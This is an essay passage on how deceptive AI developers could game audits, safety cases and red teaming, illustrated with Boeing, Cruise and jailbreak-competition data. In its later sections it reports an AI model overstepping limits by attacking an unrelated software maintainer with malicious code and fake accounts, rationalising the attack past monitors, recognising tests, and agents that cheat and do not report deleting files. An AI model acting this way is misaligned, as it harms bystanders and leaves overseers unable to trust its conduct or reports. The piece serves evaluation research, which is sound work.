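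Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the auditor asks the model about 100 of each. It approves 50 men and 50 women, which looks fair. The company then switches to a model that gives the same 200 answers but approves all the other men and rejects all the other women. This model approves 950 men and 50 women, a gap of 90 percentage points. The company could equally favour the women by the same amount. After a perfect audit result, the true gap could be anything from 90 points in favour of women to 90 points in favour of men, a range of 180 points out of a possible 200.

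The theorem gives this range for any audit of a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers:

range = 2 − (share of group 1 asked about + share of group 2 asked about)

The formula depends only on how many people in each group the auditor asked about, not on which people they were or whether the auditor chose each question in light of previous answers. Godinot and colleagues call the theorem "No need to aim", since no strategy gives a better guarantee than picking people at random. If a model is very simple, such as one that approves everybody above a certain income, one answer is enough to infer a lot about the others. But a completely flexible model can treat every applicant as a separate case, so the auditor would have to ask about 95 per cent of each group to narrow the range to 0.1.

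No real model is completely flexible, but a weaker version of the theorem covers models that can fit any answers to a limited set of questions and still perform well on the rest. Godinot and colleagues also tested four common types of model on data about students, criminal defendants and adults' incomes, with audits covering a tenth of each data set. More flexible models gave the company more room to manipulate the result, although the effect was much smaller for the data on defendants.

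The proof concerns yes-or-no decisions and differences between groups, so applying it to a frontier model is an analogy. It also describes what a company could do, which may be far more than it would do. Still, the analogy gives reason to doubt a published list. Large language models are very flexible, and any list covers a tiny share of what people might ask them. A developer that knows the questions in advance can prepare the right answers, so it does not even have to switch models after the audit.

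Picking questions at random is not enough either. In the loan example, the company can still switch models afterwards, however the auditor chose the 200 people. The auditor also needs a way to make the company keep the model it submitted. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) illustrates the practical risk with a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice. In other cases, companies delayed or withheld data they had promised, or supplied data with errors that undermined published research. Those errors may have been honest, but deliberate ones would have had the same effect.

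### Do checklists help an assessor see through a fraud?

Accounting researchers have run experiments on a related problem. Auditors often use a list of warning signs, or "red flags", to judge whether a company's accounts are fraudulent. The list might include a board that one family controls or managers whose pay depends on ambitious sales targets. The auditor fills in this list, whereas an AI developer answers a questionnaire about itself, so the experiments are evidence about the reviewer's part of the process when the other side is trying to deceive.

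Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* describes a 1989 study in which Karen Pincus gave some auditors a questionnaire about warning signs of fraud and had others judge the same cases without one. The questionnaire made no significant difference when there was no fraud, but when there was, the auditors who had it rated the risk of fraud lower than those who did not. Pincus suspected that they had considered fewer of the relevant facts, or that the questionnaire had led them to balance good signs against bad ones while the other auditors concentrated on the bad.

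Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found the same using a real fraud case that the American financial regulator had prosecuted. They had 69 auditors assess the risk and plan an audit. Some received a standard checklist of risks, and some received a standard audit programme, which is a ready-made list of checks to carry out. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned a less effective audit, judged against a plan that a panel of experts had approved, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist than those without it. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more willing to consult a specialist, so a checklist that lowers risk ratings may also make auditors less likely to consult one.

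Wood's own, later experiment gives a more mixed picture. She asked 140 auditors from four large firms, with about three years' experience on average, to rate the risk of fraud at an imaginary textbook publisher on a scale from 0 to 9. Half the cases contained strong warning signs. Some auditors read only relevant facts, and others also read irrelevant ones, such as that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays. For the cases with strong warning signs, the average ratings were:

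| Facts in the case | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |

With only relevant facts, the auditors with the checklist were more suspicious than those without it, contrary to what Pincus had found. Adding irrelevant facts removed this advantage. Wood's explanation is that a checklist encourages people to compare a company with a typical fraud, so every harmless detail that doesn't fit makes fraud seem less likely. Each average comes from only 15 to 20 auditors, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But a deceptive company controls how much irrelevant material it sends, and the experiment suggests that this material works best on an assessor with a checklist.

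Bourke and Van Peursem (2004) reviewed the field in *Detecting Fraudulent Financial Reporting* and concluded that research had not consistently confirmed the value of such lists. They also described a statistical model that assessed the risk of fraud more accurately than practising auditors. It combined a few warning signs, including rapid growth and managers who lied to the auditors or evaded their questions. A list may therefore be a good way to collect facts even if the people who use it are poor at weighing them. However, such models tend to raise many false alarms, and auditors then ignore them.

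Changing assessors' instructions may also help. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant risks when they had to explicitly connect the warning signs to the managers' goals. In *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets*, Chui (2010) had 85 accounting students judge a case after prompting some of them to think like a fraud specialist, who doubts that neat records prove anything. His results suggest that this can improve judgements of fraud risk. An AI assessor could likewise ask what the developer stands to gain from each answer before ticking it off.

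### A precise question makes a lie provable

Fixed lists do have one clear advantage against a liar, because they can require specific answers that other people can check. If a developer has to state which outside team tested the model for hacking, when the team finished and how many exercises the model solved, a former employee or the testing firm could contradict a false answer on any of the three. Volkswagen could hardly argue that its cars' compliance with the emissions limit was a matter of opinion, because the limit was a number and the company had certified that it complied.

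This advantage depends on someone checking. In the detection model, the list covers a danger 60 per cent of the time and the reviewer notices a true admission 80 per cent of the time. If a deceptive developer tells the truth only 10 per cent of the time, the chance of detection is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 5 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the careless developer.

Now suppose the assessor picks some answers at random and demands proof. A check that exposes a lie also reveals the danger, so there are two ways to detect it:

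P(detection) = P(hazard raised) × [P(answer true) × P(reviewer notices) + P(answer false) × P(check exposes it)]

If the checks expose 20 per cent of false answers, the chance of detection is 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 16 per cent. This is three times the chance without checks, but less than half the chance of detecting a careless developer. The checks would have to expose about 53 per cent of false answers to make deceptive and careless developers equally likely to be detected. Even perfect checks could not raise detection above 60 per cent, because they cannot expose something that nobody asked about.

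The checks may also make developers more honest. If the risk of exposure persuades the developer to tell the truth half the time, detection rises to 30 per cent with no additional checks. Whether this happens depends on the penalty. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, a lie worth $10 million to the developer still pays on average unless the penalty is more than $50 million. Developers with a lot to hide are more likely to be caught. If a developer tells five separate lies, each with a 20 per cent chance of exposure, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one is exposed.

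### Secret and random tests

Keeping test tasks secret makes it harder for a developer to cheat, as random checks do for a questionnaire. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with 2 per cent of the tasks in a very large collection. If the assessor publishes 100 of the tasks, the developer can train the model to behave well on those, and the test will find nothing. If the assessor instead draws 100 at random after the developer has handed over the model, the chance of finding at least one failure is 87 per cent. As in the loan example, this result applies to the model on sale only if the developer cannot replace the tested model afterwards.

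The assessor can also use a published and a secret set of requests together. A model that refuses 99 per cent of the published requests but only 70 per cent of equally difficult secret ones has probably learned the published set. The assessor cannot tell from the gap whether the developer arranged this or the requests leaked into the training data by accident, but knows not to trust the higher figure in either case.

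Financial auditors have a similar technique. Chui mentions that an expert panel recommended adding forensic methods to every audit, such as counting a company's cash or inventory without warning. A company can prepare a warehouse for a visit on a known date much more easily than it can keep every warehouse in order all year.

Test questions are hard to keep secret. Each use reveals them to the model, and often to the developer that runs it, and the BrowseComp leaks suggest that researchers who write about a test reveal some of it too. An assessor therefore needs a steady supply of new questions of similar difficulty. Secrecy also prevents developers from pointing out a faulty question before it counts against them, although the assessor could publish each set after retiring it.

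In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers remove descriptions of specific tests from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits the case so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments. The proposal would also depend on the developer's cooperation, so it suits an honest developer whose model might otherwise learn to recognise tests.

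A secret question can still look like a test. Li and colleagues used several differently worded questions to have three leading models judge records from well-known benchmarks. On average, the models classified the records as tests more than 83 per cent of the time. New items in the same style would probably be just as easy to recognise. Regulators had to test cars on the road so that the software could not tell the test from ordinary driving. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is to build the tests from real customers' work, with its typing errors, unfinished files and changes of mind.

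## How a deceptive developer steers its own safety argument

A developer that writes its own safety case chooses which questions to answer instead of having to prepare for someone else's, so it may be able to mislead an assessor without writing anything false.

Suppose again that a developer knows its model can help a beginner break into a company's network. It could limit its safety case to the model without a web browser, although most customers will connect one. It could discuss attacks on software at length and leave out attacks that trick employees into revealing their passwords, which the model is good at. It could pick exercises that the model tends to fail, run them several times and report only the lowest score. Volkswagen had to hide software in its cars to beat a test it had not chosen, but this developer can get the result it wants by choosing the scope, the attacks and the exercises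 itself.

A deceptive developer deliberately leaves out the parts of its safety case that would reveal the danger, whereas gaps left by carelessness, like those in the Nimrod's safety case, could be anywhere.

### A test that is just convincing enough

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can sway a rational decision-maker just by choosing which evidence to produce. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but has to report the full result.

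If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, an investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get 60 by designing an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed it, but still has no better option than to convict all 60.

A developer that designs its own safety test is in a similar position. Suppose that 80 per cent of models are safe and that a regulator approves a model only if it is at least 95 per cent confident in its safety. With no evidence, it rejects every model. The developer therefore designs a test that every safe model passes and that an unsafe model passes with probability q. The chance that a model which passes is safe is:

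P(safe | pass) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2q)

The developer wants the highest q that keeps this figure at or above 95 per cent, which is about 21 per cent. The regulator then approves 84 per cent of models, including about a fifth of the unsafe ones.

Suppose a fifth of dangerous models are dangerous only because they can trick employees. A thorough test of software attacks will catch all the other dangerous models but pass that fifth, even if the developer doesn't rig anything.

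No test could get more than 84 per cent of models past a regulator that reasons correctly, because at least 95 per cent of approved models have to be safe, and there are only enough safe models to meet that requirement for 84 per cent. If the regulator insists on 99 per cent confidence, the developer can get only 4 per cent of unsafe models through. However, a test that can provide that much confidence may not exist yet for frontier models, and without one the regulator would have to reject the safe models too.

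Real regulators are easier to persuade than this one because they don't know what share of unsafe models a test lets through. If a regulator believes the share is 21 per cent when it is really 50 per cent, the regulator will be 95 per cent confident when it should be 89 per cent confident.

### Running the test until the model passes

The prosecutor has to report the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court ruling that requires American prosecutors to disclose important evidence in the defendant's favour. A developer that tests its model in private may have no such duty.

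Suppose the developer can run the same test five times, with independent results, and show only the best one. An unsafe model now passes at least once with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.21)⁵, or about 69 per cent. If the regulator believes that there was only one run, it approves all of these models:

| Test | Unsafe models that pass | All models approved | Approved models that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
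| Reveals every danger | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Designed by the developer, run once, result published | 21% | 84% | 95% |
| Designed by the developer, run five times, best result shown | 69% | 94% | 85% |

The regulator still thinks it is 95 per cent confident, but 15 per cent of the models it approves are unsafe, three times as many as it expects. In practice, repeated runs of one test on one model would not be fully independent, because a model that can solve an exercise will often solve it again. The developer can make the runs more varied by changing the prompts, tools or exercises between them.

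Drug companies have had the same opportunity. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose results were due to the American authorities in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors met the one-year legal deadline for only about 41 per cent of them. Many of the late results may have been harmless, but Merck delayed the release of trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. The paper adds that companies falsify data less often than they hide or delay it, and that they usually face harsher penalties for falsifying it. A developer with something to hide therefore takes less risk by leaving out bad results than by fabricating data.

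### What silence tells a suspicious regulator

A regulator that expects hidden results can draw conclusions from what is missing. Kamenica and Gentzkow trace this line of work to two 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom about a seller who must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. Milgrom's later review, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), describes a salesman who displays a chart on which one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A sensible buyer will wonder which charts the salesman didn't show.

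The argument is known as "unraveling" because developers give up their silence one after another. Suppose five developers have run the same hacking test, and their models solved 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the exercises. If all five keep quiet, the regulator assumes the average, 50 per cent, for each. The developer whose model scored 10 per cent will publish, since its real score makes it look safer. The average of the remaining four is 60 per cent, so the developer with 30 per cent publishes as well. The developers with 50 and then 70 per cent publish for the same reason. Only the developer with 90 per cent stays silent, and everyone can infer that its model scored highest.

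If the regulator knows that a developer has run its test five times, it can likewise treat every missing result as a failure. Safe models always pass this test, so one failure proves that the model is unsafe. An unsafe model passes all five runs only about 0.04 per cent of the time, so the extra runs no longer help the developer.

The developer can regain its earlier position, though. Dai and colleagues point out that someone who can run a known number of extra tests can make them all meaningless and publish every result, which proves that nothing is hidden. The regulator then has one informative test, designed by the developer, which 21 per cent of unsafe models pass. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) likewise finds that the original outcome can survive when the sender may hide results, because the receiver takes that possibility into account. Suspicion can therefore undo the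 harm from hidden reruns, but the developer still chooses the test.

Unraveling works only if the regulator knows there is something to disclose. Suppose a published test has left a regulator 85 per cent confident that each of 1,000 models is safe, enough for a limited release but not a full one. Half of the developers can also run a decisive second test, which they do in private, and the regulator cannot tell which half. Those that find their model safe publish the result, and those that find it dangerous say nothing. The regulator therefore has no second result for 575 models, of which 425 are safe. If it still allows a limited release of these, it allows the release of 75 models that their developers know to be dangerous and 75 dangerous models whose developers don't know. If it refuses, it blocks 425 safe models whose developers had no second result to publish.

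Dai and colleagues proved that this doubt can hurt the sender too. The sender does worse than it would if it could rule out hidden tests when the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and when selective disclosure could improve on some results of the sender's best public test. Honest developers therefore have a commercial reason to want everyone's tests on a public register. If the decision is only to approve or reject, publishing the first test result would be enough. A model that failed could not win approval by passing later tests, because safe models always pass, and a model that passed would already be approved.

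### Boeing's flight-control software

The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can happen in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft against detailed regulations, so Boeing did not write a safety case in the strict sense. But the manufacturer writes much of the analysis, including the assessment of what could go wrong and how bad it would be.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the model before it, and they made the nose pitch up in certain tight, fast turns. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS could act only at high speed and could move the tail no more than 0.6 degrees.

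MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should never lead to a catastrophe, so a rating of "catastrophic" would have made the single sensor very hard to defend. Boeing's own judgement of the danger therefore determined whether this fixed requirement applied.

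Boeing had evidence against that judgement. In 2012 simulator trials, one test pilot dealt with the problem in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating on the assumption that some pilots would be slow. Boeing mentioned the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. Boeing's engineers may have sincerely regarded the slow pilot as an exception, since the FAA's own guidance presumed a quick response, but the FAA could not take into account a result it had never seen.

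In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it could act at low speed, including around take-off and landing, and move the tail by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. An international review later found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or some of its safety documents to describe the low-speed function. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff had seen it in test flights.

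That reply is partly right. In a 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that it had told the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, but not the separate FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing badly wanted that group to require only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet, because simulator training would cost airlines far more.

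In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot noticed in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, since no one had told them. Up to that point they had been careless, but Boeing admitted that the two men then kept the low-speed change from the training group. In January 2017 the chief technical pilot reminded the group to delete MCAS from its report, saying it worked "way outside the normal operating envelope". The report the group published that July didn't mention MCAS, and neither did the pilots' manuals.

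A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS. The training group did not learn what the software could do until after the first crash.

The deception that Boeing admitted was in conversations and emails about training, which were separate from the safety assessment. The safety assessment rested on a poor assumption, omitted an unfavourable result and was partly out of date. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing's silence about its test data was deliberate. An assessor who looked only for lies in the safety assessment might have found none, even though its main conclusion was wrong.

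### Cruise's robotaxi

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also struck her. The taxi's software misclassified this as a side impact, and the taxi pulled forward about 20 feet, according to Cruise, dragging her.

The next day Cruise briefed officials. According to Luu's notes on the later investigation, California's Department of Motor Vehicles claims that Cruise did not disclose the movement after the impact and played a video that ended before the dragging. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

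Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. As Fortune (2024) reported, the firm found that Cruise had meant to play the full video at every meeting with government officials, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Cruise never said aloud that the taxi had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise showed journalists an incomplete version of the video. Some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who would brief regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Those colleagues found out when they watched the video with the officials.

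Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. But Smart Cities Dive reports that the Justice Department and the financial regulator had opened their own investigations. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road-safety regulator. In November it admitted to prosecutors that it had tried to influence the road-safety regulator's investigation by submitting a false report, which described the crash but left out the dragging. It agreed to pay a further $500,000.

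In this case, too, the proven falsehood was in a separate disclosure. The investigations dealt with what Cruise told officials after the crash, not with the company's argument that its cars were safe without a driver, so Cruise is weak evidence about safety cases. The crash does suggest that reviewers of a safety case should ask whether anyone had considered what the car would do with a person underneath it. If Cruise's engineers had claimed that the car always stops safely after a collision, the claim was wrong but may not have been a lie.

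### Do linked claims, the burden of proof and liability catch a liar?

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a long argument is hard to fake. Its claims are linked, so a developer that falsifies one has to change the others to match, and an alert reader may notice any contradiction that remains. A bare "yes" on a questionnaire gives the reader much less to check.

One part of the FAA knew that Boeing's MCAS operated at low speed, while another believed that it operated only in fast, tight turns. Boeing's internal documents described the result of a pilot reacting slowly as catastrophic, but its assessment rated the danger lower. No single reader had all of this until after the first crash. The committee says information about MCAS was scattered among FAA groups that had little contact with each other. A deceptive developer can keep a contradiction between two documents from being noticed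 by giving them to different readers.

Linked claims also offer little protection against omissions. An invented test result may conflict with the test date, the model version or the staff records, but the remaining claims are still consistent when a developer leaves out a real result. The 69 per cent of unsafe models that get through after five runs do so with a real test result.

Another defence is that the developer bears the burden of proof, so gaps count against it. The persuasion model already includes this burden, since the regulator rejects every AI model that comes without evidence, yet it still approves 21 per cent of the unsafe ones. The burden also has to apply to every part of the argument. The FAA's training group agreed to delete references to MCAS because Boeing assured it that pilots would not encounter the software in normal flight. If the group had required Boeing to state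 the current speed range in writing, Boeing would have had to disclose the change or lie in writing.

These cases support liability more than any other defence, though it mostly took effect after the event. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion in 2021. The evidence included the technical pilots' messages, and the company's false claim, like Volkswagen's about emissions, was specific enough to disprove.

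The threat of such a penalty did not prevent the deception. In 2014 the chief technical pilot joked in an email that he would get the blame for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars" if the FAA required more training. His incentive to avoid that requirement was immediate and personal. Boeing eventually paid many times that amount, but only years later, and the total was presumably that large because people had died.

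The consequences after 2021 were also uneven. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). A judge nevertheless dropped the criminal case in November 2025 at the government's request, though he said he disagreed (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Victims' families have had some success in civil courts, where one jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

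Both cases came to light because people were hurt. If a regulator spots a contradiction in a draft and the company quietly corrects it, there is no scandal to study, so regulators may catch more liars through linked claims than these two disasters suggest. Relying on proof that arrives only after an accident would also be risky with a frontier model.

Holding the person who signs a safety case liable is also a weak safeguard because that person may not know the truth. The Cruise staff who briefed officials had not heard about the dragging, and Boeing's technical pilots first described MCAS wrongly because no one had told them about the change. If only knowing lies are punishable, a deceptive developer can withhold the truth from the person who signs.

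## What red teaming adds to each, and where it stops

Red-teamers attack the model directly, so they do not depend on what the signer of a safety case knew and can pursue weaknesses that no question or claim mentioned. But they, or whoever pays them, decide what to try and when to stop, so a report that they found nothing means little unless it describes how hard they looked.

### What a pass means

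A fixed test ends when the model has attempted every item, whereas red teaming ends when the testers run out of time, money or ideas. Microsoft staff who had tested the company's products explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that red-teamers imitate real attacks on the whole system, while safety benchmarks tend to examine only the model. Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against testers who adapt their attacks.

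A simple formula shows how much the effort matters. Suppose testers are equally likely to succeed in every hour of work and need T hours on average to defeat a safeguard. The chance that they find nothing in t hours is:

P(nothing found) = e^(−t/T)

If finding the weakness takes 10 hours on average, a team will miss it about 2 per cent of the time if it works for 40 hours and 67 per cent of the time if it works for four. These figures are rough, because real testers may speed up as they learn or slow down as they run out of ideas.

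With either team, the developer could truthfully answer "yes" to ALTAI's question about red teaming. The four-hour team would give a careless developer false confidence and let a deceptive one earn that "yes" with almost no effort. Asking how many hours the testers worked, which version of the model they tested, and what they found would at least distinguish the two teams.

In a safety case, the developer has to explain what the red teaming proves. Suppose the developer claims that nobody will get past the safeguards that stop its model from helping with hacking, and its evidence is that experts tried for 40 hours and failed. If the average time to success were under about 13 hours, the experts would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of succeeding, so the developer can reasonably say the average is probably longer.

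But an average of just over 13 hours would not keep everyone out. If 1,000 equally skilled people each spent an hour on the product after its release, they would succeed about 75 times. Most users are less skilled than the experts, though they can learn from one another. The red teaming supports a claim that the safeguards resisted experts for 40 hours. To support the original claim, the developer needs another argument, for example that it would notice and block people who keep trying.

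### How much the practice varies

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed cases from the AI industry and the research literature. They found that the scope, structure and criteria of red teaming varied, and that it was unclear what the term meant or what role it could play in regulation. They thought companies might use it effectively in private, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". They proposed a bank of questions to guide future red teaming, which would use a list to improve the practice that is supposed to supplement lists.

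*Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes the warning further, arguing that because each company can start from the threats that match its own idea of safety, it can adjust red teaming until it mainly serves to reassure the public. Microsoft's staff, who have more reason to defend red teaming, also acknowledged in 2025 that many questions about how to conduct it were open and that doubts about its effectiveness were healthy.

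Results also depend heavily on who does the testing. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, runs public competitions in which people try to break through models' safeguards. One dataset in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 26 models and 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke through 157,308 times. Only 1,179 participants, about 26 per cent, ever succeeded. If a developer picked five of these participants at random, there would be a 22 per cent chance that none of them would find a way through. Many of the unsuccessful participants probably gave up quickly, and a developer would try to hire better testers, but a careless developer may not know how to recognise them.

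When enough people attack a model, someone usually gets past its safeguards. In a month-long challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or about once in every 29 attempts. In a later competition, 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and no model "came out clean", according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

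### Safeguards that take longer to defeat

AISI measures how much expert time is needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took 40 times as long in the newer system. AISI still found one in every system it tested.

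Results vary widely around the average. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that defeating one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. He said robustness also varies between companies and with the kind of access testers have. He credited the improvement to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate programs that check conversations for signs of harm, and said that greater capability alone does not make models more robust.

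A developer therefore cannot use a good result on biology to support a claim about hacking. By the formula, an hour of testing would almost always find a weakness that takes ten minutes to find on average, but would miss one that takes five hours about 82 per cent of the time. If a safeguard takes 40 times as long to defeat, testers need 40 times as long to be equally confident in a clean result. If a company improves its safeguards but keeps the same testing budget, it will get more clean reports, some of them because the testers ran out of time.

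### What the July 2026 test of Mythos 5 revealed

In July 2026, while measuring how well several models could hack, AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

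A score on this exercise would have shown only whether the model retrieved the data. AISI discovered something it had not set out to measure because the exercise let the model act in unexpected ways and AISI examined what the model did. Neither a question list nor a safety case would have had to name the danger beforehand.

The behaviour was also rare enough that a smaller test could have missed it. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that the attack on the maintainer occurred in only one. If the true rate of that attack is close to one in 43, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a 79 per cent chance of never seeing it.

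The July test was not red teaming in the strict sense, because no tester adapted to what the model did. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), came closer. It replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. On a long task, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The investigators added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it about the situation.

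After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every observed run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked under conditions in which, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

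An assessor who asked Mythos 5 a standard question would therefore have got the right answer and missed the danger. But the size of this gap depends on how the question is worded. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

The findings also matter for safety cases that rely on monitoring. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by asserting, on bad evidence, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion from an earlier incident that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A developer that claims a monitor will catch misbehaviour has to answer this defeater. Anthropic did not dispute how serious the July behaviour was. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm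 in July Attack* that the company described severe overreach and dishonesty.

The July test is weaker evidence about the products customers use. AISI ran Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That set-up is right for learning how the model itself tends to behave, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards would have stopped it.

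In August, AISI also could not yet tell when the models had understood that their actions were real. The replays only partly settled this, because the maintainer in them was simulated, so a model that said so was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because some models also say this in real use.

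Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but it also showed more signs of suspecting that it was being tested. The investigators excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

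Internet access made the July test realistic but also exposed strangers to an attack. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its hacking tests. It has since kept some of the open-endedness by building a practice company network with no deliberately planted way in, which it used for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models broke into the network. A test like this can reveal an unexpected route through the network, but probably not a decision to attack somebody outside it.

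Testers also tend to find the kind of problem they look for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported no confirmed sabotage by four models in simulated scenarios. The July incident involved a different model and a different kind of misconduct, so it does not contradict that result, but readers would have been wrong to take the result as general reassurance.

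After the incident, AISI wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack people unrelated to its task, and ran eight models through them. Other models attacked as well. AISI thus turned an accidental finding into a standard test, so it could ask every model the same question.

### The same 25 scenarios for every model

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

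The table gives the rates for seven of the 20 models, using Gray Swan's tracker and *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
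| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios and judged them all by the same standard, so a buyer can compare models without relying on the developers' descriptions. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is too large to be chance, though the gap between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent could easily be. Separate red-teaming reports would not have established the larger gap, because if one company's testers find three problems and another's find 30, the second company may have the worse model or the better testers.

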